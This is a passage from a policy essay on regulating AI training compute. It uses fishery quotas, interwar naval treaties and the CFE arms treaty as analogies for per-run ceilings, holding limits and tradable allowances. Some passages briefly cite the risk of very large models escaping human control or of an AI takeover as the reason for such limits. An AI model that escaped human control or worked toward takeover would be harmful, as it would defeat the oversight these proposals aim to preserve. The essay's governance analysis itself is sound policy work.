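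An ownership limit therefore does little to control who uses the quota. A skipper who holds no quota can fish for several owners, but the boat limit caps their combined catch on that boat. Boat limits are also easier to check, because landing records identify the boat, whereas ownership can run through several companies and private contracts.

A developer that reached its holding limit could similarly pay another company to train a model with that company's allowances. The per-run ceiling would still apply if the regulator could identify a training run as reliably as fishery regulators in Alaska identify a boat.

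### Protection or waste

The low price of Class D quota hurts anyone who sells it, but it helps people with small boats enter the fishery without outbidding the owners of large ones. By 2015, people who had not received quota in the first allocation owned 56% of the halibut quota and 53% of the sablefish quota. The council also credits the restrictions with spreading jobs and income across more communities.

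Aspelund (2025) notes that trade restrictions can increase demand for workers or keep earnings from becoming concentrated, which matters if workers can't earn as much elsewhere. In Alaska, the quota programme probably eliminated several thousand crew jobs even with the restrictions, although the remaining jobs are likely safer and better paid.

Some fishers argue that the boat limits leave fish uncaught. The Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands are remote and expensive to reach, and fishers have testified that a boat cannot land enough there under the limits to cover its costs. In 2015, boats caught 27% of the sablefish catch limit in the Bering Sea and 37% in the Aleutians, compared with 99% in southeast Alaska.

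Regulators have suspended the halibut boat limit in most of these remote waters from 2023 to 2027. But 55% of the halibut quota there went uncaught in 2024, according to *Halibut/Sablefish* (2025), a market report from the quota broker Dock Street Brokers. In 2015, when the limit still applied, no more than 7% went uncaught in any part of the region. The suspension may have helped some boats, but the limit was clearly not the main reason boats stayed away in 2024.

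### A fishery with a 30% ownership limit

Amendment 80, another quota programme in the same waters, has a much looser ownership limit. It began in 2008 and covers large trawlers that catch flatfish, Atka mackerel and other fish and process them at sea, according to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Final BSAI Amendment 80 Program Review* (2025). One person may hold up to 30% of the quota, or more if they qualified through catches on vessels they already held before June 2006 (eCFR). Four companies could therefore own all of it, whereas the halibut quota in the Gulf must have at least 200 owners.

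This doesn't show that a loose limit causes concentration, because the two fisheries use very different boats and may have started with very different numbers of owners. But a limit that preserves thousands of small businesses in one industry could be impossible to apply in another.

AI looks more like the trawl fishery. If each developer could hold at most 30% of the five leading developers' combined compute, OpenAI, which has about 28%, could still buy more. A 0.5% limit would force it to give up more than 98% of the compute it uses.

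## Limits on the unit and on the total in arms treaties

Arms control is a better guide than Alaska's fishing limits to how states would behave under a compute treaty, because governments that sign a treaty have no authority above them. In Alaska, one government set the limits and could punish anyone who broke them. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 limited the size of each warship and, for some types, the total tonnage of each navy. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited how many tanks and other weapons each Cold War bloc could have and let countries within a bloc reassign their shares.

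The limit on ship size is the closer match to a per-run ceiling, because a navy with unused tonnage could build another battleship but not one above the size limit.

### Battleships had both limits

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. The treaty also limited the total battleship tonnage of each navy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

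| Navy | Total battleship tonnage | Ships of the maximum size that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| United States, British Empire (each) | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 |
| France, Italy (each) | 175,000 | 5 |

The negotiators made exceptions for existing ships. Britain kept the *Hood*, at 41,200 tons. The limit for aircraft carriers was 27,000 tons, but each navy could build two of up to 33,000 tons, partly so that it could reuse hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. Developers partway through a very large training run would probably ask for similar exceptions to a compute treaty.

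A refit could add at most 3,000 tons to an old battleship, and only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. MIRI's separate limit on further training of existing models is similar.

The size limits also covered ships that a member's shipyards built for other countries. Without this rule, a British yard could have built a 50,000-ton battleship for a navy outside the treaty. A compute treaty would need the same rule for data centres, or a cloud company in a member state could host an oversized run for a foreign customer.

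Members could not sell or give warships to another navy at all. The totals were therefore fixed national quotas with no trade between countries.

### Cruisers had only one limit

Cruisers are smaller, faster warships that protect or attack merchant shipping. The Washington Treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the total, so a navy could build as many as it could afford.

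Navies soon started building cruisers of exactly the maximum size. According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), by 1927 the British Empire had 13 of these "treaty cruisers" under construction, Japan had eight under construction or planned, and the US Congress had authorised eight. By 1929, the United States had built, begun or authorised 23. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), there were about ten times as many treaty cruisers worldwide as battlecruisers, which numbered seven.

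The article blames the treaty, arguing that the First World War had shown the value of light cruisers with 6-inch guns, and that navies wanted the larger type mainly because it was the most powerful the treaty allowed and other navies had it. William Bridgeman, who led the British delegation at the 1927 Geneva naval conference, similarly complained that accepting the 10,000-ton limit had led Britain to start a building programme, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

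This explanation fits Britain better than the United States. Britain had naval bases around the world and could make good use of 6,500-ton cruisers, by the Naval Institute article's estimate. The United States had few bases and needed ships of 9,000 tons or more to carry enough fuel, so American cruisers might have been about as large without the treaty. Without a limit, the race might also have continued past 10,000 tons. The limit restrained the largest cruisers, but it also seems to have led some navies to build larger cruisers, closer to the limit.

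A per-run ceiling could likewise lead a developer to train at the maximum size when it would otherwise have trained a smaller model, especially if governments or investors treated a maximum-size run as a sign of being at the frontier. An aggregate cap can't prevent this, but it limits the number of such runs. With an aggregate cap of Q and a per-run ceiling of c, developers can do at most Q/c maximum-size runs in a period, just as the United States could have at most 15 battleships of 35,000 tons. Cruisers had no limit on total tonnage until 1930.

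### Why a total was hard to agree

The Geneva conference failed to agree on a total for cruisers. The American delegation wanted a single total of up to 300,000 tons, which each navy could divide among ships as it liked. Britain wanted at least 70 cruisers, mostly small, and a strict limit on the number of large ones.

Bridgeman said that a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns was two and a half times as powerful as any cruiser with 6-inch guns. He said that agreeing to a total and letting the Americans fill it with ships of any size was like "asking Britain to close her eyes and open her mouth" (press report held by the National Library of New Zealand). Late in the conference, Britain and the United States could agree on a total of 450,000 tons but not on how to divide it between large and small ships, according to Time.

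Bridgeman's objection applies equally to a compute treaty that caps only total compute. If a government accepts such a cap without knowing how large its rival's biggest runs will be, it has agreed to very little.

American officials then looked for a "yardstick", a formula that would convert ships of different sizes, ages and guns into equivalent tons. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's main expert on arms limits, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because the smaller gun fired faster. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60% of a new one, while the navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, thought 50%. The Americans did not tell the British which values they were using. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, later recalled that Jones had once called the yardstick camouflage.

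Jones compared guns and Bridgeman compared whole ships, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But each favoured a formula that suited his own navy. Countries would probably have the same argument over a compute treaty that used a trading ratio between large and small runs.

### The London Treaty: tonnage could leave the top class but not enter it

The United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed on cruiser totals in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The treaty classed cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* lists these limits.

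| Limit | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruiser tonnage | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruiser tonnage | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyer tonnage | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |

The American total for heavy cruisers was exactly enough for 18 ships of 10,000 tons. By then the negotiators assumed that navies would build each ship up to the limit.

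Each navy could move tonnage between light cruisers and the even smaller destroyers, up to 10% of the total for the class that received it. The United States, for example, could add 14,350 tons of light cruisers if it gave up the same tonnage of destroyers. No navy could use this rule to build more heavy cruisers.

The United States could also exchange heavy cruisers for light ones. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it chose not to build, it could have 15,166 tons of light cruisers, about half as much again as the 10,000 tons it gave up. A simpler explanation for this figure than the yardstick is that it made the two cruiser fleets equal in tonnage, regardless of the ships' value in battle. If the United States made all three exchanges, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, for a total of 338,998 tons, almost exactly the British total of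 339,000.

These rules are very close to a two-tier design, although each navy could exchange tonnage only among its own ships. A navy could move tonnage fairly freely among smaller ships and got a bonus for giving up its most powerful cruisers, but no exchange could increase the number of those cruisers. A compute regulator could similarly give a developer extra allowances for inference if it gave up a permit for a large run, and refuse exchanges in the other direction.

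The treaty had another rule to stop navies from building only the largest ships allowed. Destroyers could weigh up to 1,850 tons, but no more than 16% of a navy's destroyer tonnage could go into ships above 1,500 tons. For the United States, that was 24,000 tons, enough for 12 destroyers of the maximum size. Without the rule, it could have built 81. In a compute market, a rule that no developer may use more than 16% of its allowances on runs above, say, half the ceiling would directly discourage developers from crowding runs just below the ceiling. They would still have an incentive to crowd runs at the new threshold.

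### More power in the same tonnage

Once the treaties fixed the weight of ships, designers tried to get more fighting power out of each ton. In the treaty cruisers, they sacrificed armour for speed and heavy guns. A US naval constructor who spoke to the American delegation in London called the result "an artificial type" that broke the rules of good design.

When the London Treaty limited heavy cruisers, designers turned to large light cruisers. The Naval Institute article had already pointed out that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as many shots a minute as an 8-inch gun, so a light cruiser with enough guns might defeat a heavy one at short range. Japan gave its Mogami-class cruisers fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre that counted as light. After the treaties expired, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

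The Mogami class shows a risk of ceilings that might not last. Developers could train a model up to the legal limit, save it, and continue the same run as soon as the treaty ended. The saved model would give them a head start, much as the Mogami hulls gave Japan one.

Some navies lied about the weight of their ships. Japan declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons, but the finished ships were much heavier. Italy's Zara-class cruisers also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The treaties required navies to report the displacement, length, beam and draught of new ships, so rivals could check whether the figures were plausible, but nobody had the right to board the ships and measure them.

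Even honest figures were not always comparable. The treaty defined a new ship's tonnage as its weight fully equipped but without fuel, while existing ships kept the weights their own navies had given them. At Geneva, the British revealed that their battleships came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's method, compared with the 580,450 listed in the treaty. A register of training runs would have the same problem if it accepted developers' old compute figures without recalculating them by a common method.

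The treaties had some value despite the cheating, because a limit that some navies exceed modestly can still prevent ships several times larger. But a modest excess matters more for compute if the ceiling is close to a dangerous level of capability.

The CFE Treaty limited the number of weapons but not their quality. It counted a tracked vehicle as a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn in every direction. An army could replace an old tank with a far better one and still use only one unit of its quota. Better algorithms similarly let a developer train a more capable model under the same FLOP ceiling. But counting tanks is much easier than weighing ships, and the treaty gave inspectors the right to watch countries destroy their surplus weapons.

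### Limits that rise when others exceed them

Under the London Treaty, any of the three countries could exceed its tonnage limits if it judged that warship construction by an outside power threatened its security. It had to tell the others how much more it wanted and why, and they could then increase their own tonnage in proportion. The clause mattered because France and Italy had not accepted the new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

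Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which ended two years later. A second London treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, dropped the national totals but kept limits on individual ships. Battleships could still weigh up to 35,000 tons. Their guns were limited to 14 inches, or 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused to join (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand). Japan refused, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

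The tonnage limit did not rise automatically, so Britain, the United States and France negotiated an increase to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ships.

Such clauses help a treaty survive when an outsider exceeds its limits, because members don't have to choose between quitting and falling behind. But they also let the outsider influence every member's limit. Navies could accept this because their main concern was the balance of power, and a matching battleship restored it. If a compute ceiling exists because very large models might escape human control, a second oversized run doesn't remove the danger of the first and may double it. Such a clause would suit a treaty about national advantage much better than one like MIRI's.

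### A total for each bloc and a limit for each country

The CFE Treaty is the nearest precedent for allowances that states can transfer to one another but that no state can accumulate beyond a fixed limit. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and no country could have more than 13,300. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the limit on each country was meant to keep any of them from holding more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total. That limit was still two-thirds of one bloc's total, so it left the Soviet Union dominant within its own alliance.

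This is a holding limit rather than a per-run ceiling, because it restricts each country's total holdings but not the power of any single tank.

The members of each bloc divided its 20,000 tanks among themselves and notified everyone of the result. They could change the division later. If Hungary wanted to transfer 100 tanks' worth of quota to Poland, for instance, this is how it would have worked:

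1. Hungary agrees to lower its maximum by 100, and Poland raises its own by 100.
2. Both notify all the other members, including NATO's, at least 90 days before the change.
3. Poland stays below 13,300, and the bloc stays within its total and the limits for each region.

NATO's consent was not necessary. But Poland couldn't claim the extra quota just because Hungary had scrapped some tanks. Under the treaty, a fall in one country's holdings gave no other country a right to more. The same rule in a compute treaty would prevent one government from claiming allowances that another had left unused.

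The treaty did not forbid payment for quota, but governments negotiated the shares rather than using a market. The treaty therefore provides no evidence about prices or gains from trade.

### Dividing the Soviet share

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, before the treaty took effect. According to a Federation of American Scientists history, NATO countries could not ratify the treaty until the successor states agreed who owned the Soviet weapons and who had to destroy the surplus. The successor states reached a deal in Tashkent in May 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) lists each state's share.

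| Country | Maximum number of tanks |
|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 |
| Belarus | 1,800 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia | 220 each |
| Moldova | 210 |
| Kazakhstan (its European part) | 0 |
| Total | 13,150 |

After the split, the limit of 13,300 no longer restrained any country. Russia could have taken over the quotas of all the other successor states and still been 150 tanks below it. The Tashkent agreement prevented this with a stricter rule, under which a country could raise its maximum only if all the interested successor states agreed. A compute regulator that broke up a dominant developer would have a similar problem, because a holding limit set for the original company could be high enough to let the new companies merge again.

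The agreement also provided for one future transfer. Belarus and Ukraine had quotas of 585 and 416 armoured personnel carriers for guarding strategic missile sites, and these quotas would pass to Russia as the sites closed. A compute treaty could provide for transfers in the same way, for instance when a country shuts down a data centre.

By the end of the cuts, the successor states and their former allies had 19,061 tanks, below the limit of 20,000 (another Federation of American Scientists table). Russia had 5,492, about 900 fewer than its quota, so it had little reason to seek quota from its neighbours. We can therefore learn little from its compliance about how it would have behaved if it had wanted more.

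Russia's main difficulty was with the regional limits. It could keep no more than 1,300 of its 6,400 tanks in its northern and southern border districts, including 600 in storage. In 1996, the other members gave it three more years to comply. It still had to remove or destroy 97 tanks and 697 armoured vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russia Given 3 Years to Meet Limits on Arms*.

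### Transfers between rivals

NATO could easily let Hungary transfer quota to Poland in 1990 because the Warsaw Pact's total stayed the same. The treaty did not allow transfers from West to East, which would have changed the balance it was meant to preserve.

This arrangement made less sense once the alliances changed. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, but under the treaty they still belonged to the eastern group. Poland could transfer quota to Russia but not to Germany, its new ally.

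Later that year, the members agreed to replace the bloc totals with a limit for each country. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) would have let any member transfer quota to any other and removed the limit of 13,300 tanks. Instead, it would have let a country raise its maximum in each five-year period by only 40 tanks or 20%, whichever was greater, and never by more than 150 tanks unless every other member consented.

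| Starting maximum | Largest increase in five years without everyone's consent |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40 |
| 500 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 150 |
| 6,400 | 150 |

At that rate, a country with Russia's 1992 quota would have needed 230 years to reach the old limit of 13,300. A limit on the rate of purchases can therefore work as well as a fixed limit on holdings, and it gives rivals time to react. For AI, the period would have to be months rather than years.

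The agreement also let some countries trade quantity for readiness at a ratio of four to one. These countries had to keep part of their quota in storage, and could move one more tank into active service by giving up four from their overall maximum. A country with a maximum of 1,000 tanks, 800 of them active, could have activated 20 more by lowering its maximum to 920. The most it could have activated was 40, which would have left it with 840 tanks, all active. The London Treaty was stricter, because a navy could not trade lighter ships for an extra heavy cruiser, however many it gave up.

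These rules never took effect. NATO countries refused to ratify the agreement because Russia had not kept commitments it made during the negotiations, according to RFE/RL. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

Transfers among allies have a working precedent, but these treaties offer none for transfers between rivals. A compute treaty between the United States and China would be safer if it fixed a total for each side and allowed trade only among countries on the same side. It would also need a rule for countries that change sides. If such a country took its allowances with it, the balance would shift without any trade between rivals. If it had to leave them behind, its new allies would have to supply its compute from their own total.

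## What a leading AI developer could still do with bought compute

Even if a per-run ceiling works as intended, including its rules for adding up related runs, the leading AI developer can still buy allowances and use them for anything except a run above the ceiling. When the London Treaty stopped navies from adding heavy cruisers, designers put more guns on light ones. An AI developer would adapt more easily, because most of its compute already goes to things other than its largest run.

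### Where the compute goes now

OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, and research took about half of its total compute in 2025. Anthropic's split looks similar. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of 60 to 40.

These figures are estimates, not measurements of chip use. The Anthropic numbers come from press reports of the company's year-end projections. For MiniMax and Z.ai, stock market filings give the total spent on research compute, but Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs.

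Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies should publish audited figures on how they use compute. In their hypothetical sample report, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and only 19% to serving customers. That customer share is well below the 2025 estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while GPT-5's final training run that year was smaller.

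In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing capacity for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, while the capacity for other models rose by 17%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined capacity, which fell by only about 2%. One week of data can't show how valuable the replacement work was, but researchers clearly had other uses for the chips.

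Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute a year, half for serving customers and half for research, including 5 units for its largest training run. A limit of 2.5 units per run cuts that run in half. The developer then buys 50 more allowances.

### More runs at the ceiling

The 50 allowances would cover 20 more runs of the maximum size. The developer could use them to train separate models for video, programming or biology. MiniMax already divides its training compute this way. Denain and Wu estimate, with a wide margin of error, that one video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025. Such runs are mostly an ordinary gain from trade, unless a specialised model is dangerous in its own field.

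The developer could also train several versions of the same model and keep the best one. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations better than a single run, and the best of 20 is 1.9 better, so going from five runs to 20 adds less than going from one to five. Developers don't publish how much their full-size runs vary, so it is hard to say how much better the best model would be in practice.

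### Better methods for the next run

Experiments may be a better use of the allowances. They can help the developer get more out of its next run, even though that run is still limited to 2.5 units. The developer could even test ideas at full size, whereas one without a ceiling usually has to test them on small models and hope they still work on a much larger one.

Research speeds up by less than the increase in compute, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule:

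relative research speed = (relative research compute)^0.51

If the developer puts all 50 allowances into research, it doubles its research compute and works about 43% faster. If better algorithms would otherwise have cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the rate in MIRI's proposal, they now cut it by a factor of 3^1.43, or 4.8. After a year, the bought compute is worth as much as making the run 1.6 times larger. After a year and a half, it makes up for the halving of the run. If the ceiling had cut the run to a tenth of its size, catching up would take almost five years.

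Parrack's figure is a rough guess, and some methods may work only above the ceiling, where nobody can test them. But the calculation suggests that a mild ceiling would hold the leader back only briefly, while a strict one could do so for years.

The developer would also gain, again by a factor of 1.6 a year, on a rival with half its research compute if the rival had to discover everything for itself. In practice, rivals learn from publications and rumours, and by training on the leader's outputs. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should therefore need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, since it puts an unusually high share of its research compute into final runs. Z.ai doesn't, and two companies are too few to test the idea.

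Research can also make a later increase in the ceiling more dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang". If a government delays training runs but not research, developers accumulate better methods and use them all at once when training resumes. After three years at the rate above, the first new model would benefit from a 27-fold improvement in algorithms. The problem is milder under a per-run ceiling, because developers keep training and can use most improvements as they find them. When the ceiling rises, the sudden jump would come mainly from the larger training runs it allows.

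### More computation for each answer

A model can often do better on a problem by working longer or making several attempts. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this inference gain. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (small pieces of text). Developers can also build better software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.

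Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not prepared models for such tight limits.

A larger training run uses extra compute once, but longer answers use it every time. Suppose the developer in the example needs 2.5 times as much compute per answer to make up for the ceiling on training runs. Offering the longer answers to all its customers would raise the compute used to serve them from 50 units to 125, and the 50 allowances it bought wouldn't cover the 75-unit increase. It would probably reserve the longer answers for its best-paying customers and its own researchers. The aggregate cap therefore limits how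 widely a developer can use this method, but it would do little to stop a small, dangerous project that needs only a few thousand very good answers.

### AI agents that do research

A developer can also use bought compute to run AI agents that write code and manage experiments. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices. Emberson describes the growth in this spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

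OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, puts the median at $2,400 a day. It estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. Success depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models.

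The best evidence that agents speed up a whole company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

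*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This finding is more important for a per-run ceiling because, if METR is right, limiting the size of runs would not have addressed the main cause.

The estimate of twice the speed is much less certain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

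Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the research idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. The Decoder reports that METR saw a related pattern in earlier tests, in which agents often solved simple, low-budget tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder.

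These results fit together if agents are currently much better at carrying out research than at directing it. In that case, a company with many good researchers would get more progress from bought compute than a company without them, which would favour the leader. If agents also learn to direct research, compute will matter more and staff less, which could favour the leader even more.

### How much of the lead would survive

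The case against relying on a ceiling is that it limits about a twentieth of the leader's compute, and the leader can still buy the rest. With that compute it can run more experiments than its rivals, use more AI agents and give its customers longer answers. Each of these also helps with its next capped run. A real leader might therefore keep its share of the compute, as firm A did when it could split its work.

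Supporters of a ceiling can accept all of this and still want one, because its main purpose is to stop a developer from training a model far larger than any that researchers have studied. Twenty models at the ceiling are likely to have fewer surprising abilities than one model twenty times larger, and better methods usually arrive in smaller steps, which gives regulators more time to notice a problem. The alternatives also use up allowances. Because rivals can train models of the same size, the leader's advantage depends more on methods they might copy.

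The reply is convincing for a regulator that fears sudden jumps in capability, but less so for one that wants to prevent concentration, because the leader could still have the best model.

Several kinds of evidence could show how well other uses of compute replace a larger run:

- Regulators could compare models trained with the same amount of compute by developers with very different research budgets. If the developer with the largest budget pulls further ahead each year, the ceiling is leaving its advantage intact.
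- Evaluators could test one model with 1, 10 and 100 times the usual computation per answer, to see when the gains run out.
- METR could repeat its assessment at several companies and publish more of the evidence. Tests like Owen and Bye's could give agents larger budgets, to see whether more compute produces better ideas or only more attempts.
- Once a market existed, regulators could watch the price of allowances when they lowered the ceiling. As in the four-firm example, the price should fall if the leader has no other use for its compute and hold steady if it has equally good ones.

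The price would be the easiest of these signals to collect, but it also depends on anything else that changes demand for compute, such as a popular new product. A regulator would need several changes in the ceiling before it could trust a pattern in the price.

### Limits on what the compute is for

A regulator that finds the ceiling too weak could also limit what developers do with the rest of their compute. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share that goes to capabilities research, which includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities research or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check these reports, which Larsen and Dean call verified compute allocation disclosures.

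The table shows its sample report before and after a shift away from capabilities research. The columns don't quite add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A small part of the customer compute also counts towards the cap, because the company trains on the results. This brings the capabilities total to 66% before the shift and 20% after it.

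Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by about a year. They are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. They expect the delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting regime, such as Plan A or MIRI's.

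A cap that cut research from 66% to 15% of a developer's compute could plausibly delay research by about a year. It would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.4. OpenAI's compute budget has roughly tripled in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a developer's compute kept growing at that rate, 15% of it would equal the original 66% after about 16 months. The delay would happen only once, because research compute could then grow as fast as the developer's total compute.

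Combining this cap with a market creates another problem, because a developer can raise its research limit by buying allowances. A developer that buys 100 allowances, mainly to serve customers, can use 15 of them for more research. In the four-firm example, A's 60 units under free trade would allow 9 units of research and B's 30 units would allow 4.5, so A would keep its two-to-one advantage. The amounts allowed under the location shares in the US chip rule also grew with each company. A regulator could instead give every developer the same fixed limit on research compute and let them trade the rest. The loss would be larger than under a per-run ceiling alone, because a developer with unusually good ideas couldn't buy more compute to test them.

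Any such limit depends on how accurately auditors can tell research from other work. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%.

Rules could also limit research by requiring companies to use minimum shares of their compute for other purposes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, so auditors wouldn't need to judge whether it was really about safety. Publication would also discourage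 companies from disguising valuable capabilities research as safety work.

A 70% minimum for customers could hurt competition. If the leader had more compute than its customers wanted at current prices, it would have to cut prices to use the surplus. Customers would benefit at first, but smaller companies might lose the business they need to survive.

It would also prevent companies from moving much compute from customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute from customers with cutting capabilities research. Early safety work that uses customers' compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% in one case, and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. But the starting probabilities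 are assumptions, and the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show whether a much longer delay would be safer.

Regulators could also target research agents directly by requiring companies to use only older models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on research compute because it slows research immediately. They think combining the cap with a delay on new models would be best, since the delay has more lasting benefits.

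A holding limit caps a developer's total compute but lets the developer decide which uses to cut. Suppose the five leading developers share a fixed total of compute and none may hold more than 20% of it. OpenAI, with about 28%, would have to cut its compute by more than a quarter. If OpenAI still splits its compute evenly between research and serving customers, it could keep all 14 points of research and reduce the compute that serves customers from 14 points to 6. Slowing the leader's research would therefore also require a limit on research compute. If the limit were 20% of the world's AI compute, rather than of the five developers' total, OpenAI could buy more, since the five together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.
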